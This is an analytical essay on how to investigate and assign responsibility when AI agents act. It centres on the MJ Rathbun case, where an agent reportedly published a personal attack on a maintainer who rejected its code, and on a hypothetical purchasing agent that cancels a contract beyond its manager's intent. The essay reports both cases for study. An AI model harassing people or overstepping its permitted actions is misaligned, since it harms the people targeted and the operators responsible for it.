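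The average ratings for the two kinds of video differed by 0.34 points on a 20-point scale, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.98 to 1.67. A statistical test indicated that any real difference was smaller than two points. Viewers said they relied on how natural the robot seemed, its timing, and whether its speech matched its face and gestures. They tended to attribute rigid timing and repetitive movements to AI.

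Eight clips of 5 to 40 seconds are a small sample, and people might do better in a long conversation. The experiment also compared full human control with full AI control, and did not include a robot that a person steered only occasionally. It is useful mainly as a warning that a bystander's confident impression that "there was obviously a person behind it" deserves little weight unless the bystander can point to something more specific.

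### The evidence about MJ Rathbun

The attack on Shambaugh is a good test of these ideas because so much of the evidence is public. In his first post on The Shamblog, on 12 February, he thought it more than likely that no human had told the agent to attack him. After analysing its activity, he called the question "still unclear". He settled on his odds of 75 per cent autonomous, 20 per cent directed and 5 per cent human only after the operator had come forward.

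GitHub activity records show the account working day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack appearing eight hours in. (The practitioners in Bollinger and colleagues' study cite a 56-hour burst on a code-sharing site, probably the same one.) Shambaugh regarded the continuous activity as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. It is very good evidence that no person was typing everything, but the operator could have sent a message at any point.

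The agent also published its own account, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), which describes going from submitting the code to a public fight within two hours. It lists the commands used to look up Shambaugh's record, publish the post and link to it from the closed proposal, and mentions a broken link the agent had to correct. It doesn't identify what started the session or mention any human order. Because the account is a polemic rather than a log, these omissions are little evidence of whether a human directed the agent.

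Two hours is fast for researching and writing such an attack by hand, but it is long enough to send an order. An operator who was watching could have requested or stopped the post with a five-word message, so the exception for very fast reactions does not apply. Nguyen and colleagues state that the sequence was too fast for any human oversight to intervene, which may be true if the operator was asleep or at work.

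The table sorts the main evidence by the two questions it might help answer. Shambaugh lists most of this evidence in his account of the operator's statement. The assessments in the right-hand columns are rough.

| Evidence | Agent or human posing as one? | Autonomous or directed? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of activity, day and night | Strongly favours an agent | Almost no help |
| Long posts in quick succession, with invented details | Strongly favours an agent | Almost no help |
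| Heavy use of dashes, bold type and lists, unlike the operator's own writing | Favours an agent | Almost no help |
| Blog, comments and code all posted through GitHub's command-line tool | Slightly favours an agent | No help |
| A combative persona file | Favours an agent | Favours autonomous, if the file is genuine |
| The operator's denial | Slightly favours an agent | Slightly favours autonomous |
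| A later apology and no further attacks | Little help | Slightly favours autonomous |
| Six days of silence, then an anonymous statement | Little help | Slightly favours directed |

The most impressive evidence is all in the first four rows, and it shows only that software wrote and uploaded the post. That makes it unlikely that a human was posing as an agent. Shambaugh's only statistical argument for that possibility was an estimate that humans were behind 54 per cent of Moltbook activity, but the estimate comes from Li's timing scores, which cannot support it.

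The persona file is more useful for the second question. An agent told to have strong opinions, push back and never stand down is more likely to write an attack unasked than one told to be polite. But both copies of the file come from sources the operator could control. One was in the operator's statement, and the other in a post on the agent's blog, where the operator had shown they could upload text. The match between them is therefore not independent confirmation, and the blog's copy lacked the last few lines.

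Even a genuine file doesn't establish who wrote it. Shambaugh described two versions of the autonomous scenario. In one, the operator wrote the combative lines, which would make the attack a predictable result of carelessness. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote its own file, as OpenClaw's default text invites it to do. Lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!", with its spelling mistake, look human, while others read like AI. He thought the truth was probably somewhere between the two versions.

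The operator's denial is weak evidence because a guilty operator would probably deny it too. If 95 per cent of innocent operators who came forward would deny having ordered the attack, and 85 per cent of guilty ones would, the denial would raise the probability that the agent acted autonomously from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. The statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, also contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" between two denials. The operator probably left out a "not", but an investigator should ask.

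One reader of The Shamblog thought the attack differed too much from the agent's usual tone to be autonomous. A person's order could have caused a sudden change in tone, so the claim is worth checking against the agent's earlier posts. But the tone could also have changed because nobody had previously rejected the agent's work for being made by an AI.

Excluding the possibility that a human was posing as an agent, Shambaugh's odds are 79 per cent autonomous and 21 per cent directed. The items in the table's last column are mostly too weak to move anyone that far from even odds, so much of the 79 per cent must rest on a prior belief about how readily such an agent would attack someone unprompted. Shambaugh's belief is reasonable, and he sets out the evidence against it fairly, but another careful reader could start from a different one and end up at 50 per cent.

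### A possibility between directed and autonomous

The operator's statement suggests a scenario that Shambaugh's three leave out. The operator said that when the agent reported a comment on one of its proposed changes, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". If the agent reported that Shambaugh had closed its proposal and got that reply, the operator ordered a response but not an attack.

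The operator could then truthfully say they never told the agent to attack anyone. This scenario fits the public evidence at least as well as a direct order does, and it matters for blame because the operator would have known about the dispute and chosen not to look at it.

### Records that would have settled it

Four entries in a reliable action log would have answered most of these questions:

- The operator's messages between the closing of the proposal and the publication of the post. "Write a post about this guy", "you respond" and no message at all would point to three different findings.
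- What started the session in which the agent wrote the post, and who had created the timer if it was one.
- The persona file as it stood that night, with the time and author of each earlier edit.
- Whether the agent showed anyone a draft, and whether that person opened it.

Shambaugh had only GitHub's records, which contain none of these. He asked for the history of the persona file, and he asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This is a sensible way to expose impostors, but a matching key proves only that someone controls the account, not what they told the agent to do.

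The company whose model wrote the post may have held better evidence, because an agent normally sends its standing instructions and recent messages with each request to a model. The operator switched between providers, but that matters less here because an investigator studying one post needs only the requests from that session, if the provider kept them.

*Behind the Prompt* acknowledges that platforms could partly solve the problem by disclosing system prompts. They would also have to disclose live messages, because a system prompt could show that an agent had orders to be combative, but not that someone later told it to go after a particular maintainer.

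### A procedure for investigators

Bollinger and colleagues recommend Richards Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence analysts use to counter their own preconceptions. The analyst compares each piece of evidence with every explanation, not only the favourite, and concentrates on the evidence that fits some explanations better than others. The same technique could be applied to an agent's act.

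1. Define the act and the period in which an order could have been given. For MJ Rathbun, the act is the publication of the post, and the period for a live order runs from the closing of the proposal to publication. Check for earlier orders separately, including scheduled jobs and conditional instructions.

2. Preserve the evidence before contacting the operator. Save the public posts with their times, and ask the platform and any known model provider to keep their records. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account for this reason.

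3. Write down all the hypotheses and what each would lead you to expect. The table below covers five, including interference by a stranger, which is a real possibility for any agent that reads comments or email.

| Hypothesis | What you would expect to find | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ordered the act | A timer or notification started the session, and no relevant message came from a person | Scheduler records and the complete message history |
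| The operator asked for a response but left the content to the agent | A vague message such as "you respond" | The same messages, with a second copy from the chat service |
| The operator ordered or approved this act | A message describing the act, or a draft that the operator opened | Messages, drafts and approval records |
| Someone else steered the agent | A comment, email or web page that suggested the act | Everything the agent read in that session |
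| A person did it without the agent | No model request that matches the text, or a login from a personal computer | The model provider's records and the platform's login records |

4. Question the operator before revealing what the records show. Ask for the exact words of every message in the period, when they first saw the post, and who wrote each relevant line of the standing instructions. Compare the answers with records that the operator could not have edited.

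5. For each item of evidence, estimate how likely it would be under each hypothesis. Set aside items that are about equally likely under all of them, however striking they are. Count items from the same source once. The operator's statement and a persona file that the operator supplied are not two witnesses.

6. If the records are missing, try to reconstruct the act. Give the same model the same instructions and the same provocation several hundred times, without an order, and count how often it does something similar. If it never does so in 300 runs, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent, and an unprompted act becomes harder to believe. If it does so in 100 of them, an order is no longer needed to explain what happened, though there may still have been one. For MJ Rathbun, this would require knowing which model was running that night and whether the published persona file is the right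 version.

7. Repeat the calculation with different starting odds. If a reasonable change in the starting point reverses the conclusion, the finding should be that the evidence does not settle the matter.

If an operator refuses to hand over messages, it is somewhat more likely that they ordered the act, but people also refuse because the messages are private or because a lawyer told them to. The finding should report the refusal and what the missing messages could have shown.

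The finding should also separate what the account did, what software did and what a person ordered, because the evidence for each may differ in strength. Published descriptions of the MJ Rathbun case often don't separate them. Nguyen and colleagues write that the agent "autonomously wrote and published" the attack, which states the autonomy, the most doubtful part, as fact. The incident title in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) more cautiously uses the word "allegedly", but applies it to the publication, which is well documented, as well as to the autonomy, which is not.

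On the public evidence, a careful finding in that case might read:

The MJ Rathbun account published the post, and software almost certainly wrote and uploaded it. More likely than not, no person specifically ordered or approved the attack, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect, and the operator has not released a complete message history. The operator may have told the agent to respond without saying how. We could not establish who wrote the instruction not to stand down. The operator's messages from the two hours before publication could change this finding.

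## Measuring how much the human changed the outcome

A person who ordered or approved an act may have made little difference to the outcome. They may have approved a payment that two colleagues would have let through anyway, or spent a year clicking "yes" on recommendations they had no means of checking. Researchers have proposed two main measures of causal responsibility for such cases, one for a single past event and the other for a system over many decisions.

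### Looking back at one event

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, defined a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's choice. A party that was not a cause scores 0.

Suppose three managers vote on whether an agent may publish a report, two yes votes are enough, and all three vote yes. If one manager had voted no, the report would still have gone out. That manager's vote would have decided the outcome only if one of the other two had voted no, so N is 1 and each manager scores 1/2.

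Now suppose the report needs a signature from each of three managers in turn. Any one of them alone could have stopped it, so N is 0 and each scores 1.

| Case | N | Score of each person who agreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 vote, two votes needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 11–0 vote, six votes needed | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| 6–5 vote, six votes needed | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Three signatures, all needed | 0 | 1 | 3 |

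The scores measure how close each choice came to being decisive. They need not add up to one, so nobody can use them as percentages to split a bill. Adding required signatures to a chain leaves every signer's score at 1, but a company can lower everyone's score by having a large committee decide by majority. For example, in a vote of 1,001 to 0, each member scores 1/501.

In the purchasing example, the agent's choice to cancel the contract and the missing rule in the manager's settings both score 1, because changing either would have kept the contract in place.

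The measure can also assign responsibility for an order that turned out to be unnecessary. Suppose an operator tells an agent at 10 p.m. to publish a post that it would have published at midnight anyway. Under a simple test of whether the post would have appeared without the order, the operator is not responsible. Chockler and Halpern's definition still counts the order as a cause because it actually produced the post. The operator's score is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the analyst accepts a hypothetical case in which the midnight run takes place but fails to publish.

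### What the analyst has to decide first

Such choices about how to describe the event can change the score a great deal. Suppose one person and ten copies of the same language model review an act, which goes ahead if at least six of them approve. If all eleven approve, the person scores 1/6 when the analyst counts the reviewers separately, but 1/2 when the analyst treats the ten copies as a single reviewer with ten votes. The second description is probably better, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, but the formula doesn't determine which description to use.

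It also doesn't account for how much power each party has. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of two voters who control eight votes and three, may split them, and give them all to the winner. The first voter scores 1 and the second scores 1/2, and these scores would be the same if the first had a thousand votes and the second had one. Halpern admits that the definition is naive and suggests alternatives. One uses the share of possible changes to the first voter's choice that would make the second voter decisive, which gives the second voter 3/8. Another halves the score for every change needed to make a voter decisive, so each voter in the 11–0 election would score 1/32 instead of 1/6.

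Failures to act are even harder to assess. Anyone at a company who knew how to switch an agent off could have prevented the harm, so a purely causal account would include them all. Halpern discusses a similar case, in which a patient stays ill because none of a hundred doctors treats him. Halpern singles out the doctor assigned to the patient by ranking possible situations by how normal they are, since it is normal for the assigned doctor to treat the patient and for the others not to. The analyst may therefore need to know who was supposed to act when judging omissions, even though causal responsibility is supposed to be independent of duties.

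The definition assumes that all the facts are known, including those the person could not have known at the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a "degree of blame", which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible, weighted by their probability. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

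Suppose an operator lets an agent delete files and estimates a 1 per cent chance that it will delete something vital. If it does, the permission was decisive, so the operator's degree of blame is 0.01. If a competent operator would have estimated 20 per cent, using that estimate instead gives 0.2. Chockler and Halpern allow either calculation, and note that lawyers may argue about what a person should have known. They use "blame" as a technical term, since the formula leaves out the person's intentions and alternatives.

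### Looking at a system over time

Douer and Meyer thought this approach unsuitable for designing systems because it needs a known set of choices and a known outcome. A designer wants to know how much a person will contribute on average across future events. Their Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model uses entropy to measure that average contribution.

Entropy, which Chu and colleagues applied to the timing of Twitter posts, measures uncertainty, here in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit because it takes one yes-or-no question to learn how it landed. A coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time has an entropy of only 0.29 bits because you can usually guess the result. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero.

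The model compares the uncertainty about the final action before and after an observer learns everything on the machine's side:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

Z is the action the combined system carries out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. H(Z) is the entropy of the action, and the numerator is the entropy that remains once all the machine's variables are known. The human share is 0 if those variables fully predict the action and 1 if they do not help predict it at all.

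Suppose software recommends paying or refusing refunds, equally often, and a clerk follows each kind of recommendation 95 per cent of the time. The clerk then pays half of the refunds, so H(Z) is one bit. For an observer who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

The human share is therefore about 29 per cent. It is much higher than the 5 per cent of cases in which the clerk disagreed, because the observer does not know in advance which cases those will be.

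| How often the clerk follows the software | Human share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 0% | 0% |

The last row is correct. A clerk who always does the opposite of what the software recommends is as predictable as one who always follows it.

### A person in the loop of a weapon

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon system that detects objects and classifies each one as a target or not. They considered a human *in* the loop, where the weapon attacks only if a person authorises it, and a human *on* the loop, where it attacks unless a person aborts. The person has some independent information, knows how good the machine is and combines that information rationally with the machine's classification.

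The human share depends mainly on how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer measured this ability as detection sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for targets and non-targets. They assumed one object in five was a target. The human share fell below 20 per cent when the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the person's, and was close to zero when it was more than three times the person's. When their sensitivities were equal, the share was 40 to 60 per cent if both were high and 60 to 80 per cent if both were low.

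The human share also rose when the machine was set up with different priorities from the person's, because a sensible person relies less on such a machine even if it is a good detector. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the person, the share rose from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent if their thresholds for attacking differed by a factor of more than ten.

Because the share can be so low, Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". However, a person with a low share may still have the power to refuse. In this system the person makes the final decision on every attack, and the share is low because a rational person would nearly always agree with a better detector. For any single authorised attack, the person would have a degree of responsibility of 1, since refusing would have prevented it.

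The model also gives the same score whether the person must approve actions (in the loop) or can only object to them (on the loop), because the person receives the same information either way. Douer and Meyer say that this holds only if time is ignored, which is a serious limitation for anyone supervising an AI agent. If the supervisor is asleep, an agent that needs approval does nothing, while one that only allows objections goes ahead.

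### What people did and felt in the laboratory

The weapon analysis describes an ideally rational person. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments on what real people do, run with students at Tel Aviv University. Participants played quality inspectors and decided from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. The heights of good and defective items overlapped, so participants could not be certain. A red or green light showed whether an automated classifier had rated the item as defective or good.

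In the first experiment, the overlap was large for 30 of the 60 participants, which made their own judgement poor (a sensitivity of 1), and small for the other 30, which made it good (2.3). Each person worked on 100 items with a poor classifier and 100 with a good one, and the classifiers had the same two sensitivities. Only the last 50 items counted, to allow for learning. Participants then rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

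| Person | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest gap is in the second row. People with poor information should have left nearly everything to the good classifier, but they kept overruling it. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, below the classifier's own 2.3, so they would have done better to follow the classifier every time.

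In the second experiment, 30 people with poor information used two good classifiers. One matched the participants' priorities, and the other was so biased towards catching defects that it also flagged 65 per cent of the good items. The model predicted a human share of 12 per cent with the first classifier and 73 per cent with the second, and the measured shares were 43 and 85 per cent. Participants were overconfident again, as in the first experiment. But they also took on more of the work when the classifier didn't match their priorities, as the model predicts.

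Across the six conditions, average felt contribution closely followed average measured contribution, with a correlation of 0.94, so people had a reasonable sense of when they were contributing more or less. But a rating of 2.5 out of 7 does not correspond to a percentage, so the experiments do not show whether people felt the right amount of responsibility in absolute terms. Their ratings also depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on what they had contributed. Someone who works with an impressive agent may therefore underestimate their part in what it does.

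The participants were mostly engineering students doing a simple task, with feedback after every item. Supervisors of AI agents often learn about a mistake weeks later or never, so they probably judge their own contribution less accurately.

### A score of zero in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When an alarm indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts a cleaning cycle. If the alarm is false, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Walking over to check a tank that really is empty costs about 750 shekels in lost production.

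The alarm was right 99.975 per cent of the time. Even when the operator suspected a mistake, the tank was still empty in about 99.8 per cent of cases. Checking would waste an average of 748 shekels, while cleaning without checking would lose an average of only 11. Always obeying the alarm was therefore the cheapest policy, which made the operator's share zero.

Five employees then judged an invented case in which an operator obeyed a false alarm and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control-room operator thought the person in the story bore little responsibility, but a supervisor, two managers and a production worker held that person mostly or fully responsible. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal and warn that managers may unfairly blame people who were right to trust a machine.

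But the supervisor had a good argument. In the story, the shift manager had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank usually lasts four hours. A phone call would have exposed the false alarm with little effort. The calculation compared only two options, cleaning the tank and making a 15-minute trip to inspect it, so the score of zero depends on leaving out the call that the supervisor thought the operator should have made.

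### How the score can mislead

A high score is not evidence of good supervision. Suppose the refund software is right 95 per cent of the time. One clerk overrules it only in the 5 per cent of cases where it is wrong, and another overrules it in a random 5 per cent. If the errors are spread evenly between the two kinds of recommendation, both clerks score 29 per cent, even though the first gets every refund right and the second gets only 90.5 per cent right, which is worse than the software alone. An employee who knew the company was monitoring the score could raise it by refusing a few requests at random.

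The model also assumes that people behave the same way throughout. Suppose a clerk overrules 10 per cent of recommendations in the morning and none in the afternoon. The overall rate is 5 per cent, which gives a score of 29 per cent for the day, but the true scores are 47 per cent for the morning and zero for the afternoon. If the harmful refund went out at four o'clock, the daily score is the wrong one to use. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation for different periods to see whether the result stabilises.

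Nobody knows the true probabilities either, and the score is sensitive to them. If a clerk has overruled the software in 5 of 100 cases, the long-run rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent, which would put the human share between 12 and 51 per cent.

When operators work through approval prompts, a company with poor logs will tend to overstate how much its staff contributed, because adding information about the machine can lower the operator's share but never raise it. Suppose an agent asks permission to run 1,000 commands and the operator refuses 30. If the log records only that the agent asked, that entry is the same for every command and can't help predict which ones the operator refused, so the operator's share is 100 per cent. If the log also includes the software's risk rating for each command, and the operator refused exactly the 30 rated as dangerous, the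 share is zero.

Entropy also doesn't depend on the stakes, so the same uncertainty scores equally for a $5 refund and a $5 million payment. A supervisor who often changes the wording of emails could therefore score higher than one who intervenes once a year to stop a disaster.

### Applying the idea to a single event

Entropy describes a pattern over many cases, so an investigator cannot calculate it from one incident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two substitutes for cases where a person made the final choice.

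The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It compares three beliefs: what the person should have concluded from the machine's information alone, from their own information alone, and from both together. The human share is

D(both, machine only) / [D(both, machine only) + D(both, human only)],

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are.

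Suppose software gives a 90 per cent chance that a payment is fraudulent, while a clerk's knowledge of the customer suggests 20 per cent. If the two sources are independent and the prior chance of fraud was 50 per cent, the combined probability is 69 per cent, which is closer to the software's figure than to the clerk's. The clerk's share is about 34 per cent. If the clerk had known nothing about the customer, that share would have been zero.

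The second substitute measures how reasonable the choice was, given what the person knew. The best available choice scores 1, and a choice whose expected value is d units lower scores e⁻ᵈ. The analyst has to choose the unit before interpreting the score, because a choice that is one unit worse scores 0.37 whether the unit is a dollar or a million dollars.

Both substitutes require someone to reconstruct what a person knew at the time, which is much easier with a saved copy of the approval screen. Neither substitute helps when nobody approved the act. In that case Douer and Meyer put the human contribution at zero, as when a car brakes automatically. For an AI agent, a zero would ignore the contribution of whoever wrote its instructions.

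### Counting the configuration as a human choice

ResQu's formula accounts for the person who reviews a machine's recommendation, but not for the person who chose the machine's goal. With an agent like MJ Rathbun, choosing the goal may be the operator's largest contribution.

In an extreme case, half of all operators give their agents a combative persona and the other half give theirs a polite one. Combative agents attack someone in every dispute, polite agents never do, and nobody sends any live orders. If the analyst treats the persona as part of the machine, the persona predicts every attack and the human share is zero. The same behaviour gives a human share of 100 per cent if the analyst treats the persona as a human choice, because nothing left on the machine's side predicts the attacks.

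Studying a single operator would not help. If the persona never changes and the agent always attacks, the outcome has no uncertainty, and the formula divides zero by zero.

A measure designed for written work deals with this better. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, ask how much less surprising a model's output becomes once the human's input is known:

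human contribution = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y).

Here y is the output and x is the human input. I(y) is the surprise of the output without that input, or −log of its probability, and I(y | x) is the surprise with it. Xie and colleagues had models write texts from human material ranging from a complete draft to only a title or subject. The measured contribution fell as people supplied less. Human annotators agreed with the measure in 95.93 per cent of 1,500 comparisons, but these included only pairs whose measured contributions clearly differed.

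The same formula can be adapted from texts to acts. Suppose an agent attacks someone in 50 per cent of disputes when given a combative persona, and in 2 per cent when given the default one. The combative persona lowers the surprise of an attack from 5.64 bits to 1 bit, so it contributed 4.64/5.64, or 82 per cent. If the default agent would have attacked in 40 per cent of disputes, the combative persona contributed only 24 per cent, and the model or the default instructions would explain more of the attack.

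An investigator could estimate both probabilities by rerunning the incident with and without the combative lines. This would measure the lines' effect regardless of who wrote them, so if the agent had added them itself, the 82 per cent would not be attributable to the operator.

The result also depends on which outcome the analyst measures. If an operator types "attack him" and the agent writes a thousand-word post, the operator has supplied very little of the wording, but their contribution to whether an attack happened at all could be close to 100 per cent. A court deciding who owns the copyright might want the first figure, but the person attacked would care more about the second.

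### Extensions to AI agents

Some recent work measures influence by the options one party takes away from another. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) does this for people and automated systems moving through the same space, such as cars on a road. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the method to groups, because measuring each individual separately can leave part of an outcome unexplained.

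Neither paper is about software agents, but the idea could help in judging approvals. If an agent closes a company's old bank account and then asks permission to open a new one, its supervisor has little choice. The approval would be recorded as a human decision, but counting the supervisor's remaining options would show how much the agent had already decided.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) follows an agent through web-browsing tasks and sorts its partly completed runs into states, each with an estimate of how likely the run is to fail. An investigator can then see where a run became risky and which party's decisions were relevant at that point. The developer, for example, may bear some responsibility for releasing the agent without checking how its parts work together.

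The paper separates how much a party contributed to an outcome from who bears responsibility. Its method can calculate exact shares only after someone decides how much weight each kind of failing, such as poor testing or poor supervision, should carry. Better records cannot provide those weights. The parties would have to agree on them before an incident, because afterwards each would have a reason to prefer weights that favoured itself. Public opinion may not provide them either. In one condition of the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI whether the human had given the order or carried it out.

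## Who should answer for the act

Knowing exactly how much the purchasing manager contributed to the cancelled contract would not settle whether the manager should answer for it. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about how to decide that. The $30,000 cancellation is a useful test of their arguments because nobody meant any harm, and the manager's settings had no rule on contracts.

### The responsibility gap

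A learning machine may cause harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame, as Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument has three steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on. Neither its maker nor its operator can then predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
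3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

The first step fits how people treat simpler machines. Instructions give the operator control by explaining what a device will do. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can point out that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and that a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make some mistakes.

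The purchasing agent creates a similar problem even if its model doesn't learn during use. Nobody could have predicted that it would cancel this contract on Thursday night, and no manual listed everything it might do to keep costs down. But the second step of the argument depends on the assumption that people can't control what they can't predict. The manager could have prevented the cancellation without predicting it, by giving the agent a login that could only place orders. Similarly, a dog owner can build a fence to prevent bites without knowing when the dog will try to bite someone.

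A responsibility gap would be more plausible if the manager had blocked cancellations and tested the block, but the agent had found an unknown flaw in the supplier's website and cancelled the contract anyway. If neither the manager nor the model's developer could reasonably have foreseen this, it would be hard to justify blaming either. Most cases probably fall in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree: the less people can control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. On this reading, limited control would reduce the manager's blame without removing it.

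One reply to Matthias is that people who choose to use an unpredictable machine accept the risk. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two examples that support this. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the result. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

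The reply works only if the person knew, or should have known, what kind of risk they were taking. The driver knows that drunk driving kills people. A manager who believed the agent could only place orders did not knowingly risk losing a contract, although failing to check may have been careless. Matthias also argues that society often has no realistic alternative to using learning machines. That may be true of lifts in a 90-storey tower, but a company can easily require a person's approval before its software ends a contract.

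Another reply is that accountability doesn't require blame. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but a company can explain what happened, compensate the supplier and change the agent's login without finding anyone guilty. Matthias accepts something close to this for accidents that are nobody's fault, where insurance and taxes spread the cost. An explanation and a payment are probably enough for a lost contract, but they may not satisfy someone in Shambaugh's position, who might reasonably want a person to admit doing wrong.

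### The moral crumple zone

People often find someone to blame, whether or not it is fair. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

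One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that measurement, and the flight computer switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the pilots raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. A synthetic voice announced the stall, and the crew could have ended it by lowering the nose.

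The aircraft's design made this harder to work out. The wings eventually met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

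French investigators identified several causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback they got from the aircraft, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Elish quotes a CNN report that mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew these tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Certification rules also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so under these rules only the pilot can have failed when a handover goes wrong.

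Elish writes that the pilots should have been able to recover from the stall, but argues that their mistakes drew attention away from the people who had designed, certified and maintained the system. An MIT Technology Review article about this research distinguishes between who deserves the blame and who gets it. Elish mainly studies who gets it, but calling blame "misattributed" also requires a view about who deserves it.

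Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that by the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could not see the malfunction. The case suggests that an organisation should avoid naming a culprit in the first days after an incident, when the operator may be the only person whose part in it is visible.

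The purchasing manager is not clearly in a crumple zone, because the manager wrote the settings and had three days to correct them. A night clerk who was watching 30 agents, had not written their settings and could not see the contracts would more clearly be in one. Disciplining that clerk for missing the cancellation would protect whoever had decided to let the agents run overnight. But a manager who chose an unrestricted login to save time could also use the idea as an excuse, by claiming to be a victim of the automation. An investigator therefore has to establish how much control the person had before deciding that the blame is misplaced.

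### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep such control over the use of force, but no one had a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for it.

They call the first condition *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts had been different, its behaviour should have been different too. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

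The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them to account for its effects. It is not enough for one person to understand the first and another the second. For example, a weapon's programmers might know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this creates a responsibility gap, even though nobody intended to misuse anything.

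Neither condition requires a person to be present when the system acts, so a standing instruction could in principle satisfy both. Monday's instruction to the purchasing agent probably did not. The manager wanted lower prices to save money. If most of the $30,000 was a contract penalty, an agent that cancelled the contract for a much smaller saving was not responding to that reason. An investigator could check this by rerunning Thursday's session with different penalties. If the agent cancels when the penalty is $100 but not when it is $30,000, it is responding to the manager's reason. If it cancels every time, it is relying on the price much as the image software relied on the snow.

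Tracing may have failed as well. The manager expected to answer for the company's purchases but may not have known that the login could end contracts. If the administrator who created the login knew this but thought the agent was the purchasing department's responsibility, each had only half the understanding tracing requires.

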